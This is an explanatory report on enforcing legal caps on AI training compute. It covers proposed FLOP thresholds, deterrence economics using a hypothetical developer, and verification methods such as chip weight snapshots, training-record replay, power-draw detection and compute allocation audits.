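# Enforcing caps on AI training compute: monitoring, rewards for reporting, and insurance

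## What is a cap on training compute, and who would have to keep to it?

A cap on training compute is a rule that forbids anyone from training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. Training is the stage in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until the model does its task well. Compute is the processing work this takes. Advocates of a cap think very large training runs are the most likely source of AI systems that people could not control, and they want governments to stop such runs before they start. Developers would have a reason to break the cap, because a company that trains a bigger model than its rivals may gain a great deal. A government that adopted a cap would therefore need ways to discover violations and penalize violators.

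*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest detailed proposal. Its draft treaty would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. By their figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the limit for R1, a model it released in January 2025, and OpenAI used about five times the limit for gpt-oss-120B. The ban covers only new training, so people could go on using both models, but neither company could train another on the same scale.

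### Units, and the choice of compute as the target

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations that a chip or group of chips can perform each second. A rule can limit either the total FLOP used in a training run or the speed of a cluster of chips.

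Chips differ in speed, so proposals often count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, a processor that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single chip would need almost 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand of them would need less than 12 days at full speed, or about 23 days at half speed, the rate Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates.

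A workable rule must define which operations count and how. The same H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, so the law must state how it treats precision. It must also state which stages count as training, because developers usually follow the main run with post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or to reason through problems. Scher and colleagues give post-training its own, lower cap of 10²³ FLOP, while California's law on frontier models (the most advanced ones) adds later training to the original total.

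Advocates of a cap fear what a model might be able to do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, defend the proxy on practical grounds. Safety tests can find only the dangers that testers think to look for, whereas authorities can measure compute objectively and act on it before a dangerous model exists. The team also considered finer measures, such as the speed of a cluster's memory and of the links between its chips, both of which limit how much of its theoretical speed a cluster can use. They judged these too complex and variable to serve as a legal trigger.

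Compute also leaves physical traces. A developer can copy software and data at almost no cost, but it must buy or rent chips, and somebody must house, power and cool them. Few companies can make those chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI processors need. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments that could inspect those five companies would know of nearly every new AI chip. Existing chips can be counted too, though less exactly. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner.

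Training compute becomes a less accurate proxy for capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. If that continued, a cap held at 10²⁴ FLOP for two years would by then allow models as capable as those that needed 9×10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

Several laws already use these units, but they set reporting thresholds, above which a developer must disclose or test a model but may still train it. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies from 10²⁶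 operations. Since January 2026, its main requirements have been that large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to *United States*, Tam's survey for the law firm Baker McKenzie. A developer could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP without breaking either law if it met those duties.

The figure of 10²⁶ FLOP recurs in American bills. It defines who falls under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on AI oversight, and did the same in a Utah bill that died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Some bills use a dollar threshold instead. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep.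 Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold would exempt larger and larger training runs.

Four proposals from 2025 go further and name an amount of compute above which training would be illegal. They are the proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the figures.

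| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring required above | Limits on clusters (H100-equivalents at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 100; forbidden above about 10,000 |
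| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 1,000; forbidden above about 100,000 |

The 10²⁵ figure is less firm than the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an example of an "initial ceiling", and say that crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, an author of both papers, later classed it as a prohibition with Barten. Scher and colleagues also treat their own number as provisional. They write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, that this is a reason to set the cap low, and that negotiators could change it.

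The limits on clusters make the limits on totals easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They would reach 10²², where monitoring begins, in about a week, so compliance on small runs depends largely on trust. *A Narrow Path* relies mainly on its speed limit, under which the largest legal cluster would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations.

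Who would have to keep to a cap depends mostly on where in this thousandfold range a government sets it. A thousand H100s, which cost about $31 million at the 2025 price, could exceed the lowest cap within a month. Many start-ups and research institutes could afford that, particularly if they rented the chips. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP within four months would take about 100,000 H100s running at full speed, which would cost about $3 billion. A cap at that level would constrain a few governments and very large companies.

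### The law and the debate in December 2026

No country had a binding cap on training compute in force in early December 2026. Lawmakers have mostly taken a different approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write, publish and follow safety frameworks. Under this approach, developers still decide how large their models are.

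Deliberately slowing, or "pacing", AI nevertheless became a national political issue in the United States during the year. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did call for a slowdown in an essay of 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Two days later President Trump dismissed the calls and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday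 AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Of the bills that followed, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a compute cap. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released its outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a minimum standard that states could strengthen, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the most relevant clause, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could require developers to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is a main input, so the agency could plausibly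 set a cap under that clause, although the quoted words give no amount. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

Some proposals would slow AI without capping compute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines by what a system can do. Enforcing that ban would require judging capabilities, whereas enforcing a cap would require counting operations. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a speed limit on the use of AI to build its own successors, possibly with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could take part in that work. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

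Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are more sceptical. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they are not certain that the benefits of pacing exceed its costs. They would still prepare for it by deciding in advance when automated AI research becomes a severe risk and how to move companies' resources away from the riskiest work. Advocates of pacing have thus not agreed on a compute cap or any other single measure.

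Any law also faces a hostile president. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the Congress that sits from January 2027. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

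### The parties and what each one knows

If a legislature adopted a cap, the duty to stay under it would fall on the developer, the organisation that trains the model. The developer knows the size of every run it has made or is planning, and it has the strongest motive to hide a large one.

The company that trains a model may or may not own the chips it uses. An owner knows how many chips it holds, where they are and how much power they draw. A cloud provider is an owner that rents its chips to others, and its billing records show who rented how many and for how long. The provider can use those records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. For example, 5,000 H100s could perform at most about 4×10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers in 90 days. But the records would not show whether the customer had trained one model or twenty, or had used the chips to answer its own users'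 questions.

Employees know things that may never appear in a company's filings. An engineer who starts a training run sees how large it is, and a technician may look after a hall of machines that the company has not declared. Most of them know only part of what the company is doing, and they risk their careers if they talk. If the law required developers to carry insurance, an insurer would know what the applicant told it and what its own auditors found. The regulator starts with the least information. It knows about declared compute, meaning the chips and training runs that someone has told it about, and has to find any undeclared compute itself.

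A developer could break the cap by declaring a training run but understating its size, for example by leaving out later stages of training or presenting one large run as several small ones. It could also train on undeclared chips, or move the run to a country without a cap. To catch an understated run, inspectors must establish what known machines did. To catch a run on undeclared chips, they must first find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of enforcement to fail first as caps are lowered and the clusters needed to exceed them shrink. The regulator cannot reach a run abroad unless the other government helps.

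Under monitoring, inspectors would use records, measurements and visits to check how chips and data centres are being used. Rewards for reporting would go to people whose information led to enforcement, and would usually be a share of the penalty. Compulsory insurance would require each developer to hold a policy covering its fines or the harm it caused. Insurers would then have reason to check on a developer before selling it a policy, and to charge more if a violation looked likely.

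## When does breaking the cap stop paying?

Monitoring, rewards and compulsory insurance would all work by changing what a developer can expect to gain from breaking the cap. A government choosing among them needs to know how likely and how severe punishment must be for a developer to expect a net loss from a violation.

Most economists start from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. It assumes that people break a law when, after allowing for the chance of punishment, they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time and money. Becker used this assumption in place of theories that traced crime to upbringing or inherited traits. It is easier to defend for a company with lawyers and a finance department than for an individual burglar.

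### Two conditions for deterrence

The developer's gain from breaking the cap, G, is what it earns after paying for the training run, minus what it could have earned by obeying. F is the fine, and p is the probability that the authorities catch the developer and collect the fine.

In the simpler case, the developer keeps its gain even if it has to pay the fine, as Becker's formula assumes. It receives G for certain and on average pays p times F, the expected penalty. Breaking the cap stops paying when

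pF ≥ G, which is the same as F ≥ G/p.

The fine must be at least twice the gain from breaking the cap if the authorities catch half of all violators, and at least ten times the gain if they catch one in ten.

In the other case, the authorities also take the gain away, for example by halting the run, deleting the model or seizing the chips. The developer then keeps G only if it escapes, which happens with probability 1 − p. Breaking the cap stops paying when

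pF ≥ (1 − p)G, which is the same as F ≥ G(1 − p)/p.

The fine this requires is always smaller than the first one by exactly G, whatever the value of p.

The probability p also depends on whether the regulator can prove its case and collect the fine. A regulator that detected 80% of violations, and did both in 75% of those cases, would reach a p of only 60%. Both conditions assume that the developer cares only about the average result. The fine needed to deter a violation would be smaller for a risk-averse company and larger for a risk-seeking one.

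Becker asked more broadly how many offences a society should tolerate, given that policing costs money. In his model, the best fine equals the harm an offence does plus the cost of catching the offender, and some offences remain worth committing. The number of offences falls to zero if every offence does more harm than good and enforcement costs nothing. Advocates of a compute cap fear a catastrophe that no fine could match, so a fine equal to the harm is of little use to them, and they need one that outweighs the gain from breaking the cap.

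### Developer D

Suppose a company, Developer D, would gain $300 million by breaking the cap. It has $200 million in assets, and 40 of its staff know about the illegal run. A report from any one of them would lead to a penalty, and each decides independently whether to report. The chance of at least one report is about 33% if each person has a 1% chance of reporting, and about 70% if each has a 3% chance.

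| Chance that D is caught | Fine needed if D keeps the gain | Fine needed if D loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | $906 million | $606 million |
| 70% | $426 million | $126 million |

(The fines use the unrounded probabilities, 33.1% and 70.4%.)

D can pay only the last of these four fines. The regulator needs both the higher chance of detection and the power to take away the gain, because either one alone leaves the required fine at more than twice D's assets.

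The example assumes that a fine cannot reach the $300 million, for instance because it is a lead over rivals or cash that D has already paid out to shareholders. If the money were still in D's bank account, a court could collect up to $500 million, enough to cover the $426 million fine. Regulators therefore have a reason to freeze a suspect's earnings early.

### Why thin assets break deterrence

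A person or company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that this can happen to firms as well as individuals, and studied how it affects the care they take to avoid accidents. Someone who can lose only what they own has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond that amount.

The same holds for a fine. If D keeps its gain, no fine can deter it, even if it is certain to be caught. It would hand over its $200 million in assets, keep the $300 million gain and end up $100 million ahead. If D loses the gain as well, a fine of $200 million deters it once p reaches 60%, which is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the assets (300/500). When p is 33%, D still expects to come out about $134 million ahead. Raising the fine from $200 million to $600 million would not help at that point, because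 D could not pay the difference.

In the simplest economic theory of enforcement, the cheapest policy is to catch few offenders and take everything they own, because inspectors cost money while a fine only transfers it. This advice is weaker for compute caps, where offenders would differ in wealth. Polinsky and Shavell (1991) showed in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* that the best fine in such cases is generally lower than the wealth of the richest offenders, and may be lower than the wealth of most.

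AI developers differ widely in wealth. A company with $10 billion to lose would give up a $300 million gain from breaking the cap if it faced a 3% chance of losing that $10 billion, even if it kept the gain. Deterring D, a much smaller company, takes a 60% chance of punishment, and the punishment must also take away the gain. A regulator that could achieve only a 3% chance of punishment would deter the larger company but not D. A lower cap makes this problem worse because it binds more small companies.

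Some companies might make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. The economists Che and Spier have studied how a firm can do this by borrowing from lenders whose claims on its assets come before those of anyone it harms. Their opening example is New York City in the 1990s, when taxi and livery accidents rose by 41% and many victims who won in court could not collect their awards. One remedy they analyse is to rank a company's further borrowing behind its victims' claims. An AI company could also put an illegal training run into a subsidiary that owned almost nothing, and lawmakers could respond by making the parent company liable for the subsidiary's fines.

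Compulsory insurance is another answer, because the insurer would pay the part of the fine that D could not. A third is prison for responsible executives, which does not depend on the company's balance sheet. Becker measured the cost of a prison sentence as the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value of lost freedom. By that measure, the same sentence is a heavier penalty for people who could earn more outside prison, and senior staff at AI companies are among the best-paid employees in the world.

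### Taking the gain away

The two conditions assume that a government recovers either all of the gain or none of it, but it could easily recover only part. Each tenth of the gain that the authorities recover lowers the fine they need by $30 million. If they have a 70% chance of catching D but would recover only half of its gain, the fine must be about $276 million, which D cannot pay. They must recover at least three-quarters of the gain to bring the fine within D's $200 million.

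This favours catching a run while it is in progress. A half-trained model is worth much less than a finished one, and D would also lose whatever it had spent. If that were $50 million, the fine needed at 70% would fall from $126 million to $76 million. After the run ends, a court can order D to delete the model, but D may have copied it, and its engineers will remember what they learned. D may also have used the model to improve its other products before anyone found out.

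How long inspectors have to stop an illegal run depends on the cap. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest proposed, and D trained a model with twice that on a thousand H100s at half speed, inspectors would have about 23 days between D crossing the cap and finishing the model. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP and D used twice that on 100,000 chips at full speed, they would have about four months. Under a low cap, the law would probably have to forbid preparing an illegal run as well as completing one.

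Seizing D's chips would not raise the most that D could lose. At the 2025 price, 5,000 H100s cost about $155 million, which would be most of D's assets, and a court that took them could collect at most $45 million more. But seizure would give the government something that D could not easily hide or spend, and it would keep D from starting again immediately. If D had rented its chips, the cloud provider would bear the loss, which would give it a strong reason to check its customers carefully.

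Becker quotes Lord Shawness, who wrote that "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." Experienced judges have long held this view. Becker's model fits it only if offenders like taking risks, because doubling the fine and doubling the chance of conviction deter a risk-neutral offender equally. But certainty can matter more even to a risk-neutral D if detection also removes the gain. Each extra percentage point of p then costs D $5 million on average, $2 million in fines and $3 million in lost gain. If D could keep the gain, the same point would cost it only $2 million.

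Paying insiders to report is one way to raise p, the chance of detection. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) suggests that a whistleblower programme could make breaking an international AI agreement less attractive by making discovery more likely. The economist Robin Hanson would combine bounty hunters, to raise p, with compulsory insurance, to pay the fines.

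### The trouble with very large fines

Large fines will tempt legislators because they cost almost nothing to write into law. Becker thought a similar temptation explained why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders but punished those they convicted severely. Politicians could spend little on police and make up for it with harsher sentences.

But courts may refuse to impose such large fines. Becker noted that judges and juries might not convict when the punishment is very high, and that English courts seldom carried out the death penalty for lesser crimes even though the law provided for it. A judge who knows that a fine will close a company and put hundreds of uninvolved people out of work may look hard for a reason to doubt the regulator's FLOP count. Suppose a $906 million fine made courts so reluctant that it halved D's 33% chance of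 punishment. The fine needed would then double to about $1.8 billion, making courts even more reluctant.

A company that already faces ruin also has no reason to limit the damage. If any breach of the cap costs D all its assets, the penalty is the same for exceeding the cap tenfold as for exceeding it by a tenth, and D gains nothing by stopping early or handing over its records. Penalties that rose with the size of the run would give D a reason to keep a breach small, and a reduced fine for developers that reported themselves would give it a reason to come forward. The fine for a small breach would then have to be well below everything the developer owns, so deterring small breaches would require a higher chance of detecting them.

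### Developers that expect to win a race

The calculation changes again if a developer thinks it will fail unless it breaks the cap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes frontier AI developers as in an "existential" race for market share and lists overconfidence among the industry's problems. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, but the point about racing holds with or without compulsory insurance.

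Suppose D believes that a rival will soon make its products worthless. D then expects to lose its $200 million even if it obeys the law, so threatening to take that money does little to deter it. If D breaks the cap and escapes punishment, it has $500 million. If the authorities catch it and take everything, it has nothing, as it expected anyway. D therefore expects to gain from breaking the cap unless punishment is certain.

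D may also expect to pay late. Suppose it values money a year from now at a fifth less than money today (a discount rate of 25%), and the courts take three years to collect. The $126 million fine would then have to be about $246 million to have the same effect, which again is more than D owns. Winning might also protect D. Trout lists the prospect of a government bailout among the things that limit what a company stands to lose, and a developer that had become important to the national economy or the armed forces might expect similar leniency over a fine.

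Much of this depends on whether D expects its rivals to break the cap and get away with it. If it does, obeying looks likely to bankrupt it slowly. If it expects the authorities to catch them, it loses much less by obeying, and G shrinks. Visible enforcement against one developer can therefore make all the others less tempted to break the cap, and a single well-known violation that goes unpunished can make them more tempted.

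### Penalties in today's laws

Current penalties for a company of D's size are far below the figures in the example. Under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers that fail to publish required documents, make prohibited statements, fail to report incidents or depart from their own safety frameworks (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets penalties for much the same failures of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*).

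Both states had considered higher penalties. The maximum in California's SB 53 was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's law originally allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have fined developers up to 10% of the cost of a run's compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a run that used $100 million of compute, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

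These penalties may be adequate for the duties they enforce, because a developer saves little by failing to publish a document and anyone can see that it is missing. But if a legislature added a compute cap to either law without changing the penalties, D could break the cap and still come out $299 million ahead, even if it were certain to pay the $1 million penalty. It might not have to pay at all, because both laws apply these penalties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

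The European Union can impose much larger fines. *Article 101* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, a small fraction of D's gain. The maximum would reach the example's $126 million at a turnover of about $4.2 billion, and $906 million at about $30 billion. A company of that size would probably also gain far more than $300 million from a larger model. The Act requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

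The Commission can also take away part of the gain. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and a provider that refuses risks a fine under Article 101. A developer would then lose its European sales, but it could still use the model itself and sell it elsewhere. In the United States, the outline of the SAFE AI Act includes an emergency power to stop dangerous models. That power could deter D more than a larger fine would, if regulators learned of the run in time to use it.

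## How can a known data centre show that it kept to the cap?

A regulator can stop an illegal training run early only if it can tell that run apart from the legal work around it. In a declared data centre, the regulator already knows which chips exist and who owns them, but even a visit would not show what the chips are doing. The owner therefore has to prove that none of its chips took part in a run above the cap, and will want to do so without showing anyone its code or data.

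### Snapshots, records and spot checks

Much of the later work on this problem builds on a design in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained with about 6×10²³ FLOP.) Shavit assumed that a developer would break the rule only if it could still appear to comply. Such a developer has to cooperate with inspectors, because refusing would suggest guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

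During training, each chip holds some of the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In the first part of the design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copy those weights to the owner's storage. It would also compute a hash of the copy, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and store the hash where the owner could not rewrite it. Because the owner would not know when the next pause would come, it could not swap in harmless weights beforehand. An inspector would learn nothing about the model from the hash, but could later use it to check that the owner had handed over the true copy.

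A snapshot alone reveals little, so the developer would also keep a record of every run. This record, which Shavit calls a training transcript, contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints (full copies of the model saved during the run). The developer would have to show that training according to the record would produce the weights in the snapshot. Shavit thinks it plausible that a developer could not find a second, innocent-looking record that led to the same weights. Once inspectors accept the record, they can work out the size of the run from it.

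Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrain from the first of each pair and check whether the result was close to the second. They could not expect an exact match, because tiny hardware differences make even honest repeats diverge. They would do the retraining on a separate cluster that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection. The developer would hand over hashes of its records in advance and bring the records themselves only into that cluster.

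Two further rules would make a record harder to fake. The first would require each run to start from random numbers that inspectors could regenerate, so that a developer could not declare one long run as several short ones. This rule does not fit post-training, which starts from a finished model, so a law that counted post-training towards the total would also need a rule linking each run to the model it started from. The second would require the developer to commit to its data and settings before training began. This does not easily fit reinforcement learning, in which a model may produce its own data during training.

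The inspectors would not have to visit every chip. Suppose an illegal run used n of an owner's C chips. With a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those n chips would save at least one in a 30-day period, so a randomly chosen chip would carry evidence with probability q = 0.95n/C. The number of chips that inspectors must check over a year to have a 90% chance of finding evidence is

s = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − q).

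The table applies Shavit's formula to the caps proposed in 2025, for an illegal run spread over a year on H100s at full speed.

| Threshold | Chips the run would occupy | Inspections a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year if the owner has 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 7,600 | 76,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 317 | 760 | 7,600 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 31,700 | 7 | 75 |

Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, about 76 inspectors could check a company with a million chips, even under the lowest cap. They would confirm the serial number of each chip they inspect and read its log. They would also look for signs of tampering, because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its electronic protections.

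The 90% figure applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold. A snapshot taken before a run passes the threshold doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. To catch runs at the cap itself, a regulator would have to set the threshold at half the cap and inspect twice as many chips. Inspectors might also find the evidence up to 30 days after the run ended, by which time the developer could have copied the model. To address this, Shavit proposes setting the threshold lower still and sampling continuously.

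The harder problems are technical. Researchers had fooled early versions of the re-running test by 2023, and Shavit left the search for a secure version to others. A secure test would have to withstand a developer willing to spend more on forging a record than it had spent on the illegal run. Data centres also use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell that work from training. Until someone found one, owners would have to keep some chips outside the scheme and could use it to show compliance only for the rest.

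### What researchers have tested since

Firmware that logs weights on the chip is moderately feasible and one to five years away, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Researchers have made more progress on the re-running test. *OVIG* (2026) notes that exact replay is difficult in software tuned for speed, and describes a test that allows small numerical differences up to a limit set by experiment. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a signed record of training. A checker rejects the record if an unknown program signed it or if the finished model does not match an entry in it. Otherwise, the checker compares the recorded steps with a replay.

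*SciCheck* (2026) bounds the chance that an inspector who re-runs part of a developer's record will miss invented segments. If the developer invented a share f of the segments, and the inspector re-runs k segments that the developer cannot predict, that chance is at most (1 − f)ᵏ. Re-running 29 segments is therefore enough for a 95% chance of catching a record that is 10% invented. In the paper's small-scale tests, re-running that many took between one and four seconds.

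*SciCheck* deals with people who claim training they never did. A developer that breaks a cap by hiding training in a declared data centre must make the same kind of false claim, because it has to invent other work to account for the chips' time. But it may need to invent very little. A thousand chips, enough to break the lowest proposed cap, are only 1% of a 100,000-chip data centre. To have a 95% chance of catching a record that is 1% invented, an inspector would need to check 299 segments.

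Mathematical proof could eventually replace re-running. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular language model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), producing the proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as generating the reply (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips such as the H100). That is too much for an operator to do for every reply, but proving one in a thousand, chosen at random, would add only about 7% to the GPU time. However, FlashProve covers inference, the use of a finished model. Proofs for routine training of large models still take too much computation, according to *OVIG*.

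Other methods measure the electricity that chips draw, without relying on the chips' own software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil around the cable to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU. Kimpson fitted a detector to the declared work, which was inference and idling, so that it would flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When training alternated with inference, the detector found all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on a single Nvidia H200, using models that were not in their classifier's training data.

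A three-second delay is far shorter than Shavit's 30 days, but single-chip results may not carry over to a large site. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip did the same, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is too few to establish a rate. Inspectors could wait for several chips to raise an alarm together, but someone would have to show that this still caught disguised training. The detector also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the operator trained a model during that recording, the detector could later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording.

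Two other studies use different signals to detect training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the power draw of a whole facility, in which training produces a regular rhythm that inference lacks. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that can be collected without slowing the chips, and its tests included 59 disguised training jobs. All these methods detect training of any size, so they suit a hall whose owner has declared that it does no training. If the owner declares some training, inspectors still need records to tell how large each run was.

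A different approach is to monitor the data entering and leaving a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway on the site's external cables that would record and time-stamp a hash of all this traffic. The regulator could later ask the operator to show that its declared work accounted for the traffic. The design is only schematic, but it would work with existing chips and would not require either side to trust the other's processors.

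All of these methods will sometimes flag honest work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that this complicates deterrence. Deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction, but the arrangement soon collapses if inspectors treat every fault as a deliberate violation. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough checks that ends in a finding of either error or cheating.

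### Disclosing how a company divides its compute

An auditor can also start from the company's own records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down. The auditors would have to verify that the compute they could see was divided as reported, and that the company had no other compute. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

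Lifland prefers a limit on research compute to a limit on training runs alone. If companies delayed training but kept improving their algorithms, they would build up unused progress and could jump ahead once large runs resumed. Lifland argues that a rule on training runs would need the same audit, because otherwise a company could train on compute that nobody was checking.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an audit in which the company would log every job's GPU-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also point to the code, the data and any further jobs it had started. For an inference job, it would list the model and, unless the customer had a no-retention agreement, the transcript. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers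 and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they made AI more capable, and the company would estimate how much compute had stood idle.

The company would publish its total compute use in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify the totals. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 21% to serving customers, 4% to safeguards and 4% to other research, and 7% is idle. The company would also publish its conversion ratios, an estimate of its error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. A mislabelled project that took up 1% of that category would have a 26% chance of appearing in one report and about a 70% chance of appearing at least once in four reports. Publishing its description would help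 only if a reader could recognise it as false.

These published shares cannot show whether a company kept to a cap, because the 64% could be one large run or a thousand small ones. The regulator would need the logs, in particular the pointers between jobs, to add up all the training behind each model.

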